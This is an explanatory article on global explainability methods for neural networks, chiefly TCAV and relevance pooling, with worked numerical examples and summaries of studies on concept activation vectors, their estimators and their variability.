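# How TCAV and relevance pooling explain a model across a whole dataset

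## Explaining a model's behaviour across many inputs

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) and relevance pooling are explainable AI methods that describe how a trained machine-learning model behaves over a class of inputs or a whole dataset. A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which properties of an input the network uses. Explanation methods probe or trace the trained model's computation and express the result in terms people understand, such as regions of a picture, words, laboratory values or named visual concepts.

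TCAV can test whether a concept matters to a model when that concept is not one of the model's inputs. For example, an analyst may want to know whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" class. The classifier receives only pixel values, none of which is labelled "stripes", so the analyst needs a way to introduce the concept. Relevance pooling suits models whose inputs already have names. If a hospital's model predicts readmission from forty measurements per patient, such as age and blood pressure, it can show which of them drive the predictions over ten thousand patients.

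### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes why a model made one prediction on one input. For image models, it is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is the same size as the input and uses the colour of each pixel to show how much the corresponding input pixel mattered to the prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a class, a group or a whole dataset.

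*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, gave two reasons to doubt that many heatmaps add up to a global explanation. Each heatmap depends on a single picture, so a person has to inspect the pictures one by one and judge the class by eye. The person also has no control over which concepts the map picks up. In the paper's example, the ears are brighter on the heatmap of one cat picture than on the heatmap of another. A person cannot tell from these two maps how important ears are to the class "cat", and a hundred more maps would help only if there were a rule for combining them. Kim and colleagues added that local explanations of two inputs from the same class can contradict each other, which lowers users' trust.

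A heatmap also shows where the evidence is in an image, but not what feature it represents. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics over many small patches of an image and scores the result. In pictures of sheep, the Fisher vector model's heat lay on the fleece and partly on the surrounding grass, while much of the network's heat lay along the animal's outline. The researchers concluded that the Fisher vector model relied on the texture of wool and the network on the shape of the sheep. That is a sensible reading, but they had to infer "texture" and "shape" from the positions of the heat.

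The same study shows what a summary over a class can add. On one picture of a horse, the Fisher vector model's heatmap highlighted almost only the bottom-left corner, where the researchers looked closely and found a copyright tag. When they removed the tag, that model's heatmap changed completely, while the network's hardly changed. One picture was not enough to tell whether the model depended on such tags in general or only in this case, so Bach and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of many horse pictures. The bottom-left corner stood out again. The two models' test scores on horses did not reveal the problem. Average precision, a standard measure of classification quality, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.

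Some global methods use no real inputs. In activation maximisation, a computer searches for an artificial input that maximises the model's score for a class, with a penalty for extreme inputs. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) described the results of the simplest version as mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. Better versions produce realistic pictures, but a single picture may still misrepresent a class that has several typical forms. TCAV and relevance pooling instead compute a quantity for each of many real inputs and then summarise those quantities.

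### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list of numbers, called its activations. A layer with $m$ neurons produces $m$ activations for each input, so each input can be treated as a point in an $m$-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. In an image network, a layer's output is often a block with a width, a height and a number of channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long list. For example, a block of 14 by 14 positions with 512 channels becomes a point with 100,352 coordinates.

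The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The model then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A class's probability can therefore rise just because another class's logit fell, which is one reason to study the logit itself.

Choosing a layer $l$ cuts the network into two parts. The lower part, $f_l$, turns an input $x$ into activations $f_l(x)$. The upper part, $h_{l,k}$, turns those activations into the logit of class $k$. The whole computation of that logit is

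$$h_{l,k}(f_l(x)).$$

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that input increases and the others stay fixed. Many heatmaps use the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels, so a pixel is bright if a small change in it would change the logit a lot. Each of these slopes describes a single pixel, and no single pixel corresponds to a concept such as stripes.

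A change towards stripes would alter many numbers at once and in fixed proportions. The directional derivative measures the effect of such a combined change. Let $v$ be a direction in the latent space of layer $l$, scaled to length one. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ for the input $x$ as

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v .$$

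The fraction is the change in the logit when the activations move a small distance $\epsilon$ along $v$, divided by that distance. The right-hand side is the dot product of the gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ and $v$, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This is a shortcut because neural network software computes gradients routinely, which avoids making the small moves one at a time.

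A layer with only two neurons is enough to check this by hand. Write the activations as $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let the logit be $h = 4a_1 - a_2^2$. The slope is $4$ for the first activation and $-2a_2$ for the second. Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one, and an input with activations $(2, 1)$. Its logit is $7$, its gradient is $(4, -2)$, and its conceptual sensitivity is

$$4 \times 0.6 + (-2) \times 0.8 = 2.4 - 1.6 = 0.8 .$$

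Moving the activations a small distance gives nearly the same result. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the activations become $(2.006, 1.008)$ and the logit becomes about $7.0079$, a rise of $0.79$ per unit of distance. This rate approaches $0.8$ as the step gets smaller.

Another input, with activations $(2, 3)$, has the gradient $(4, -6)$ and the sensitivity $2.4 - 4.8 = -2.4$. For this input, moving along the same direction lowers the logit. The upper part of a network is nonlinear, so its gradient depends on the input, and one input's sensitivity may not hold for the rest of the class. TCAV summarises the class by the share of its inputs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

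Relevance pooling uses a relevance score $R_{i,n}$, the signed amount of the prediction for data point $n$ that an explanation method credits to feature $i$. A negative score means the feature counted against the output.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $f_l(x)$ | activations of input $x$ at layer $l$ |
| $h_{l,k}$ | function from those activations to the logit of class $k$ |
| $v$ | direction in latent space that stands for a concept |
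| $S(x)$ | conceptual sensitivity: slope of the logit along $v$ for input $x$ |
| $R_{i,n}$ | relevance of feature $i$ in data point $n$ |

### Where the methods come from

Been Kim and six co-authors released TCAV as a preprint in November 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018 (Kim et al., 2018). They described an interpretation as a function from the space that represents a model's state to the space in which people think. The axes of the first space are input features and neural activations, and those of the second are concepts, most of which nobody has written down. TCAV keeps this function linear, so a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's space.

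Kim and colleagues cited Alain and Bengio (2016) and Bau and colleagues (2017), who had already found that simple linear classifiers can pick out meaningful directions of this kind inside a network. A classifier that detects stripes in a layer's activations shows that the information is there, but the rest of the network might not use it. TCAV added a derivative, the slope of the "zebra" logit along the stripes direction, which depends on how the rest of the network uses that information.

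Kim and colleagues also wanted a method that people with little training in machine learning could use. The user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. The vector $v$ then comes from a linear classifier that separates the activations for these examples from those for reference examples. The concept does not have to be one of the model's classes or a label in its training data, and the model does not have to be retrained. For one test on the class "dumbbell", they collected only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

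Relevance pooling developed more gradually, through the work of researchers in Berlin and their collaborators. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) described it under that name in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a long review of explanation methods that first appeared as a preprint in March 2020. The practice is older than the review. Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon and Sebastian Lapuschkin worked on both the review and the earlier study of sheep and horses, which Lapuschkin led under the name Bach.

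Besides averaging heatmaps, Bach and colleagues added up relevance over regions. They worked with PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of object, in which annotators had drawn a box around each object. For each image they divided the average relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average relevance of the pixels inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean relevance outside the box}}{\text{mean relevance inside the box}} .$$

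If the mean relevance is $0.2$ for pixels outside the box and $0.8$ for pixels inside it, then the ratio is $\mu = 0.25$, and the model relies mainly on the object. A high ratio means that the model relies heavily on the surroundings. The measure is rough, as its inventors pointed out, because the box around a slim object at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off, also contains a lot of background.

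The ratios for individual classes were generally higher for the Fisher vector model than for the network. They were especially high for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky are good clues, and for indoor objects such as chairs, sofas and dining tables. They were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Bach and colleagues suggested that this was because all three appear in streets, so a street does not help a model tell them apart. For boats, the average heatmaps agreed with the ratios. The Fisher vector model's heat was concentrated in the lower part of the picture, where the water usually is, and the network's in the middle, where the boat is. The researchers expected the Fisher vector model to do much worse on boats out of the water, but they did not test this.

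Montavon and colleagues then described pooling as a general advantage of methods that divide a prediction into shares. An analyst can draw the shares as a pie chart or histogram if the model has few input features, or add them up within groups if it has too many. In a colour image, the shares for red, green and blue at one position add up to the pixel's share, and the shares of the pixels in a region add up to the region's share. Relevance pooling includes both this summing over features within one input and pooling over many inputs, as in the average heatmaps of boats and horses.

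### Sensitivity and contribution

TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept that the user supplies. Relevance pooling usually measures the contributions of features already present in the input. Sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse because people call both "importance". For a picture of a car, Montavon and colleagues associate sensitivity with the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution with "what makes this image a car?"

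The output's sensitivity to a feature can differ from that feature's contribution. Suppose a model outputs $2x_1 + 5x_2$, and a record has $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$. The output is more sensitive to $x_2$, whose slope is $5$, than to $x_1$, whose slope is $2$. But measured from a baseline where both features are zero, $x_1$ contributes all $6$ units of the output and $x_2$ contributes nothing. Now suppose that across 100 records, $x_1$ is always $3$, while $x_2$ is $1$ in four records and $0$ in the rest. The average contribution is $6$ for $x_1$ and only $0.2$ for $x_2$, even though the slope for $x_2$ is $5$ in every record. So $x_1$ accounts for most of these outputs, but a one-unit increase in $x_2$ would change them more.

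A TCAV score of 90% for stripes means that moving towards stripes raises the "zebra" logit for 90% of zebra pictures. It doesn't measure how much of the logit stripes account for.

Relevance pooling explains a model in terms of its input features. This suits tables, where each column means the same thing in every row. Images are harder, because the same pixel position may show sky in one photograph and a hoof in the next. TCAV avoids this problem by letting the analyst choose the concepts, but it can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. If a network had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag, an analyst who tested it for manes, hooves and grass could easily miss the tag's influence. An average heatmap could highlight the corner containing the tag even if nobody had suspected it, provided that the tag was in roughly the same place in most of the pictures.

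## Finding the direction that stands for a concept

Kim and colleagues derive the direction $v$ for a concept from a linear classifier. To test for stripes, an analyst runs photographs of striped objects and a set of reference examples, usually random photographs, through the trained network and records the activations at layer $l$. The analyst then trains the classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. For an input $x$ with activations $f_l(x)$, the classifier computes $w \cdot f_l(x) + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a single number, and assigns $x$ to the concept if the result is positive.

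The points where the result is exactly zero form the classifier's boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface, or hyperplane, in more. The weights $w$ are normal to this boundary, meaning that they point straight out of it, towards the concept's side. Scaling them to length one gives the concept activation vector, or CAV:

$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} .$$

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if the layer holds no information about the concept. A late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, produces 100,352 activations per image. With so many dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate 60 images from 60 others perfectly, whatever they show, so high accuracy on the training images doesn't show that the layer represents the concept. Analysts therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on images held out of training. If that accuracy is low, the vector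 probably doesn't stand for the concept.

### Choosing the examples

An image search can supply enough pictures for a first test, as it did for "dumbbell" with 30 pictures per concept, but ready-made collections take less work. Many later studies use Broden, a collection of images labelled for textures, colours, objects and their parts. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report an average of about 50 examples per Broden concept. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, varied the number of examples for three image networks and recommended at least 60 per concept.

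Specialised fields often lack such collections of concept examples. For chest X-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues used a program to search radiologists' reports for mentions of findings such as pleural fluid, and took the matching X-rays as concept examples. Held-out accuracy averaged about 72%. For Broden's patterns in networks trained on ordinary photographs, it was 82% to 95%, depending on the network.

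The reference examples also affect the direction. If they are random photographs, the CAV for stripes points from pictures in general towards striped ones. To distinguish stripes from other textures, Kim and colleagues used pictures of dots and meshes as the references, and called the result a relative CAV. The concept examples, the reference examples and the choice of layer can also make a CAV reflect properties that the analyst did not intend.

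*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that automatically finds candidate concepts, including ones the analyst has not thought of. ACE starts with about 50 images of one class. A segmentation program divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and patches of texture. ACE resizes every piece to the network's input size, records the activations it produces, and groups pieces with similar activations. It discards the pieces furthest from the centre of their group. Each remaining group serves as a set of concept examples, and ACE ranks the groups by their TCAV scores.

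Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They examined 100 ImageNet classes. For basketball, the top-ranked group showed the players' jerseys instead of the ball. They then inspected 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

They also tested whether people could make sense of the groups by asking 30 participants to pick the odd one out of six images. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on names, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym when asked to describe a group in one word. So the groups are coherent, but a person still has to decide what each one represents. ACE can also miss a concept, because the segmentation may cut through it or too few pictures may contain it. It would reveal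 the copyright tag in the horse pictures only if the tag formed a piece of its own in many of them.

### Fitting the direction

The simplest way to compute a CAV is to subtract the mean activation of the reference examples from the mean activation of the concept examples, which requires no classifier. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the concept examples have activations $(3, 5)$ and $(5, 5)$, and the reference examples have activations $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. The concept mean is $(4, 5)$ and the reference mean is $(1, 1)$, so the difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing by this length gives the CAV $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

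Other estimators can give a different direction for the same four points. In the table below, $a_i$ denotes the activations of example $i$, and $t_i$ is $+1$ for a concept example and $-1$ for a reference example. $\bar a_c$, $\bar a_r$ and $\bar a$ are the means of the concept activations, the reference activations and all activations.

| Estimator | How it finds $w$ | CAV for the four points |
|---|---|---|
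| Support vector machine (SVM) | minimise $\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - t_i(w \cdot a_i + b)) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ | $(0.24, 0.97)$ if $\lambda$ is very small |
| Logistic regression | minimise $\sum_i \log(1 + e^{-t_i(w \cdot a_i + b)}) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ | $(0.24, 0.97)$ if $\lambda$ is very small |
| PatternCAV | $w = \bar a_c - \bar a_r$ | $(0.60, 0.80)$ |
| FastCAV | $w = \bar a_c - \bar a$ | $(0.60, 0.80)$ |

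According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV code used an SVM by default, while logistic regression is now the main classifier in the official code. In the SVM's formula, an example adds nothing to the sum if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The $\lambda$ term penalizes large weights. If this penalty is weak and the two sets are separable, the SVM finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the sets. Only the examples nearest the boundary then affect the direction. Here these are $(3, 5)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the direction from the second to the first is $(1, 4)$, or $(0.24, 0.97)$ at length one.

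Logistic regression turns $w \cdot a_i + b$ into a probability that the example shows the concept, and fits the weights to make the true labels as likely as possible. Every example affects the direction, but when the penalty on large weights is very weak, the examples nearest the boundary affect it most and the direction approaches the SVM's. As the penalty grows, both classifiers' directions turn towards $(0.6, 0.8)$ because they come to depend mostly on the means of the two sets.

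The choice of estimator can reverse the sign of an individual input's sensitivity. In the earlier example with the logit $4a_1 - a_2^2$, the input with activations $(2, 1)$ had a sensitivity of $0.8$ along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Along the SVM's direction, its sensitivity is $4 \times 0.24 - 2 \times 0.97$, or about $-0.97$. With the same network, input and concept examples, stripes appear to raise the logit under one CAV and lower it under the other.

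Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced the name PatternCAV in *Navigating Neural Space*. PatternCAV comes from predicting each neuron's activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does. With only two labels, the best prediction for each set is its mean, so PatternCAV is the difference between the two means. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) traced the idea back to Martin and Weller (2019) and pointed to a related construction in neuroscience by Haufe and colleagues (2014).

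FastCAV starts from the mean of all the examples instead of the mean of the reference examples. In the example above, the overall mean is $(2.5, 3)$, so $w = (4, 5) - (2.5, 3) = (1.5, 2)$, which is half of $(3, 4)$. The two estimators always point the same way. With $n_c$ concept examples and $n_r$ reference examples, the overall mean is

$$\bar a = \frac{n_c \bar a_c + n_r \bar a_r}{n_c + n_r} ,$$

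and therefore

$$\bar a_c - \bar a = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r} \, (\bar a_c - \bar a_r) .$$

The fraction is positive, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction, and scaling to length one removes the difference. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) proved this relation in *Concept Activation Vectors*. They also showed that, for sets of equal size, the direction found by ridge regression, another linear method, approaches this one as the penalty grows. Evidence about the direction from either FastCAV or PatternCAV therefore applies to the other.

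Schmalwasser and colleagues reported that FastCAV computed a CAV 46.4 times faster than an SVM on average, and up to 63.6 times faster. They ran both methods on CPUs, for several layers of eight image networks, with 60 concept images from Broden and 60 random images from ImageNet per CAV. They trained the SVM by stochastic gradient descent, the fastest of the three SVM programs they tried. In a late layer of the network EVA-G/14, with 812,416 activations, one CAV took 283 seconds with the SVM and 4.7 seconds with FastCAV. This speed helps when an analyst needs CAVs for many concepts, layers and samples of reference examples. FastCAV is faster because it computes simple averages instead of adjusting weights in many small steps, so PatternCAV should be about as fast.

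The researchers compared the two methods' CAVs by cosine similarity to see whether the faster method finds a similar direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors of length one, which is $1$ if they point the same way and $0$ if they are perpendicular. The average similarity was between 0.81 and 0.90 in the seven networks for which the SVM finished within four days. Held-out accuracy was also similar on average, but it differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of these cases. In one layer of the network ViT-B/16, however, the SVM reached 95% and FastCAV only 55%, which is close to guessing.

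Schmalwasser and colleagues explained such failures by the shape of the two clouds of activations. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups, uses the direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} (\bar a_c - \bar a_r) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together within each set. If they vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not turn the vector, and FastCAV gives the discriminant's direction. If they vary much more in some directions than in others, the best separator turns away from the difference of means.

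### When the separator and the concept point in different directions

Kim and colleagues described a CAV as a vector in the direction of the concept's activations, but they computed it as the normal to a separating boundary. These can be different directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations

$$a_1 = s + n, \qquad a_2 = n .$$

Here $s$ is $1$ if a picture shows the concept and $0$ if it doesn't, and $n$ is noise from something unrelated, such as the brightness of the background. Adding the concept to a picture raises $a_1$ by $1$ and leaves $a_2$ unchanged, so the concept moves the activations along $(1, 0)$.

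Suppose two concept examples have activations $(3, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and two reference examples have activations $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$, with $n = 2$ and $n = -2$ in each pair. No threshold on $a_1$ alone separates the concept examples from the reference examples, because the noise is larger than the effect of the concept. But $a_1 - a_2$ equals $1$ for both concept examples and $0$ for both reference examples, so the best separator is $(1, -1)$. Its negative weight on the second neuron only cancels the noise. The difference of means is $(1, 0) - (0, 0) = (1, 0)$, the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

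Suppose the class's logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$, whose gradient is $(1, 2)$. Its slope along $(1, 0)$ is $1$. Its slope along the separator, scaled to length one, is $(1 - 2)/\sqrt{2}$, or about $-0.71$. An analyst who used the separator would conclude that the concept lowers the logit, even though adding the concept to any picture raises it by $1$.

The contradiction remains even when the cancellation is imperfect. If $n$ has variance $1$ and each neuron also has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best separator is $(1, -1/(1 + \sigma^2))$. As $\sigma^2$ grows, this direction turns back towards $(1, 0)$, but the sign of the slope stays wrong while $\sigma^2$ is below $1$. Pahde and colleagues proved a similar result for noise at any angle. They showed that the objectives of logistic regression and the SVM both favour weights that reduce the noise, even if those weights point away from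 the concept.

The scale of the neurons can also turn a classifier's direction away from the concept's. Suppose a concept raises two activations by $(1, 1)$, and logistic regression without a penalty finds the weights $(1, 1)$. If the first neuron's activations were ten times as large, the concept would raise the activations by $(10, 1)$, but the classifier would need only a tenth of the weight on that neuron, so its weights would be $(0.1, 1)$. The concept's direction and the classifier's would then be nearly 79 degrees apart. Rescaling the activations before training reduces this problem, though Pahde and colleagues noted that analysts often skip this step.

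They then measured the divergence in trained networks, using concepts that they could add or remove. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of another collection. They also generated pictures of cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak or the wings. They took the true direction to be the change in activations between paired images with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and for all three concept types, PatternCAV had a higher average cosine similarity to this direction than the SVM did. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

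This test somewhat favours PatternCAV, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations. But it is a suitable standard for TCAV, which is meant to measure how the logit changes as a concept becomes stronger.

Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the cartoon birds, where only the defining part could identify the class. A score of 0.5 would suggest that the part had no consistent effect, so they measured how far each score was from 0.5. The largest possible distance is also 0.5. PatternCAV reached this maximum for all three networks they tested. The classifier-based CAVs reached it for ResNet18 but not for VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. The measure ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so a network that appeared to count the part against the class it defines would get the same result.

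In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make networks stop relying on the timestamps by training each one further with a penalty on its squared sensitivity along the timestamp CAV. They then used a relevance method to measure how much of VGG16's prediction came from the timestamp area. The share was 62% before the correction, 55% after it with the SVM's CAV and 26% after it with PatternCAV. For the other two networks, the share hardly changed with either method. ResNet18 did become more accurate on pictures that all carried a timestamp, rising from 54% to 73% with PatternCAV and to 59% with the SVM. But its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76% with PatternCAV and to 82% with the SVM.

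Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for detecting whether a picture shows a concept, because that task depends on separating the two sets. For TCAV, the difference of means is usually the better choice, as long as unrelated properties have the same average in both sets. If the striped pictures contain more grass than the reference pictures, the difference of means will reflect grass as well as stripes.

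### Concepts that no single direction captures

Both kinds of CAV assume that one direction can represent the concept everywhere in the latent space. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives a simple reason to doubt this. A network trained to distinguish tigers, zebras, lions and cows need not put the two striped animals on the same side of a hyperplane. Suppose the classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at $(1, 1)$, zebras at $(-1, -1)$, lions at $(1, -1)$ and cows at $(-1, 1)$. No straight line separates the striped animals from the others. Both groups have mean $(0, 0)$, so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction.

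Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept by a region instead, which may consist of several separate parts. They use a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two points are close together and small when they are far apart. For activations $a$, they define the concept density as the average closeness to the concept examples minus the average closeness to the reference examples:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{\text{concept}} \kappa(a, a_i) - \frac{1}{n_r} \sum_{\text{reference}} \kappa(a, a_i) .$$

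With the kernel $\kappa(a, a') = e^{-\lVert a - a' \rVert^2 / 2}$ and one example at each corner of the square, the density is about $0.37$ at the tiger and zebra corners and $-0.37$ at the other two, so its sign now correctly identifies the striped animals. For large sets of examples, an SVM with the same kernel finds the region with less computation. The TCAR score, the counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

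In networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, regions detected concepts in new examples more accurately than linear CAVs did, especially in later layers. Each comparison used 200 concept examples and 200 reference examples. TCAR scores also correlated more closely than TCAV scores with how often people had labelled each concept as present in a class. The correlations for digits, heartbeats and birds were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 with TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 with TCAV.

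Crabbé and van der Schaar took these correlations as evidence that TCAR gives better global explanations, but the TCAR score does not involve the logit or its gradient. The score would be 100% if all zebra pictures fell inside the stripes region, even if the rest of the network ignored stripes. TCAR scores should therefore follow the labels closely, whereas TCAV scores need not match how often a concept appears.

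Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, kept the connection to the logit and let the direction vary from input to input. They train a second model to predict the amount of the concept, $c(a)$, from the activations. Its gradient $\nabla c$ is the direction in which the concept increases fastest at that point. The concept gradient of class $k$ for one concept is

$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla c(a) \cdot \nabla h_{l,k}(a)}{\lVert \nabla c(a) \rVert^2}, \qquad a = f_l(x) .$$

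The concept gradient estimates how much the logit changes per unit of the concept when the activations change only as much as needed to produce that change in the concept. If the concept function $c$ is linear, its gradient $\nabla c$ is the same everywhere, and the concept gradient has the same sign as the sensitivity along an ordinary CAV.

In the four-animal example, the function $c(a) = a_1 a_2$ is $1$ for tigers and zebras and $-1$ for lions and cows, and its gradient is $(a_2, a_1)$. Let the zebra logit be $-a_1 - a_2$, which is highest at the zebra corner and has the gradient $(-1, -1)$. At the zebra corner, $\nabla c = (-1, -1)$ and the concept gradient is $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$, so more stripes raise the zebra logit. At the tiger corner, $\nabla c = (1, 1)$ and the concept gradient is $-1$. More stripes there move the activations further from the zebras and lower the zebra logit, and a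 single CAV could not represent both cases.

Bai and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task with a known answer, in which the concepts were sine functions of the inputs and the output was a weighted sum of the concepts. The concept gradient's mean squared error was 0.0036, about a tenth of the error of the best CAV. They then used bird photographs labelled for 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by importance and measured what share of the attributes actually present were in the top 30. With Inception v3, this share was 98% for the concept gradient and 73% for TCAV, and the gap was similar or larger for two other networks. The paper's introduction gives a lead of only 6% over the best CAV result.

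The bird test has the same weakness as the TCAR comparison, because an attribute can be present in a photograph without affecting the prediction. The sine-function task is better evidence, since the true effect of each concept on the output is known, but it is far simpler than the task of a real image network. The method also needs more data than a CAV, which an analyst can compute from a few dozen pictures. To make the second model for the birds, Bai and colleagues further trained a copy of the classifier on attribute labels from a collection of about 11,000 photographs.

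## The TCAV score and its random variation

The TCAV score for a concept is the share of a class's inputs whose logit rises when their activations move along the direction $v$. That direction depends on which reference examples the analyst draws, so the score can change with a new draw. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run may give 0.7 and the next 0.5, which would lead to different conclusions about the same network and concept.

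### From one input to a whole class

For each input, TCAV starts from the conceptual sensitivity $S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$, the slope of the logit along $v$. Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score of class $k$ as

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|} ,$$

where $X_k$ is the set of inputs with the label $k$. The label decides membership, so a zebra picture that the network mistakes for a horse still counts towards the zebra score.

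Suppose a layer has two neurons, the logit is $h = 2a_1 + a_2 - a_1 a_2$, and the CAV is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient is $(2 - a_2,\; 1 - a_1)$. For a class of four inputs, the sensitivities are:

| Activations | Gradient | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $1.4$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $0.6$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $1.2$ |
| $(2, 2)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $-0.8$ |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The mean sensitivity is $0.6$.

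### What the signs leave out

If the last sensitivity were $-8$ instead of $-0.8$, the score would still be 0.75, but the mean would be $-1.2$. The score would also stay the same if the three positive values were close to zero. A sensitivity of exactly zero does not count as positive, so a score of 0 can mean either that the concept lowers the logit for every input or that it has no effect on any of them.

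Kim and colleagues noted that an analyst could use a measure that includes magnitude. Counting only signs, however, prevents one extreme input from dominating the result and makes the scale of a layer's activations irrelevant. If a layer's activations were ten times as large and the later weights compensated, every sensitivity would be a tenth as large, but no sign would change. Mean sensitivities are therefore hard to compare across layers. Within a single layer, though, the mean takes no extra computation and would show when a few strong negative sensitivities outweigh many weak positive ones.

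Both summaries describe only very small movements. In the example, moving an input's activations a distance $t$ along $v$ changes the logit by exactly $tS(x) - 0.48t^2$. With $t = 2$, the logit changes by $0.88$, $-0.72$, $0.48$ and $-3.52$ for the four inputs, so it rises for only half of the class.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) proposed RCAV, a variant of TCAV that takes a fixed-length step along the CAV and measures the change in the class's probability. To test it, they trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes in which they had raised the contrast of cancerous tissue, so that contrast became a clue to cancer. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how each prediction moved. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.85 for RCAV and $-0.09$ for TCAV's sensitivities.

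Pfau and colleagues attributed TCAV's lower accuracy to its reliance on slopes, but their own results cast doubt on this. In the same layer, RCAV ordered 81% of image pairs correctly with a step of only 0.1, compared with 45% for TCAV. RCAV's average change also grew roughly in proportion to the step between 0.1 and 10, as it would if the response were nearly linear. Much of the difference in accuracy may come from measuring a probability instead of a logit.

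For some choices of layer, every input in the class has the same sensitivity. If the network above that layer is linear, then $h_{l,k}(a) = c \cdot a + b$ for some fixed weights $c$, and the gradient is $c$ for every input. The sensitivity is therefore always $c \cdot v$, and the score is 1 if $c \cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $c = (2, 1)$, the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives every input a sensitivity of $2$ and the class a score of 1, while the CAV $(-0.6, 0.8)$ gives a sensitivity of $-0.4$ and a score of 0.

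For this reason, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, did not compute scores for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 or of their own small network. In both networks, only averaging and a linear layer follow that layer. If an analyst trained 30 CAVs there and the scores averaged 0.9, 27 of the 30 CAVs would have a positive slope. The average would measure how much the CAVs disagree, not how the zebra pictures differ.

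Layers near the output can come close to this extreme. Pfau and colleagues found that scores moved further from 0.5 as the layer approached the output, and attributed this to the remaining computation becoming closer to linear. Kim and colleagues treat scores in late layers as evidence that the concept influences the prediction more directly. Both can be true, but a rise from 0.7 to 1 between two layers is not enough to conclude that the concept has become more important.

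### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. A relative CAV separates two such concepts by using examples of one as the reference set for the other. A score of 0.9 for stripes relative to dots means that moving from dots towards stripes raises the logit for 90% of the class's examples. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV, so the score for dots relative to stripes is 0.1, provided no sensitivity is exactly zero.

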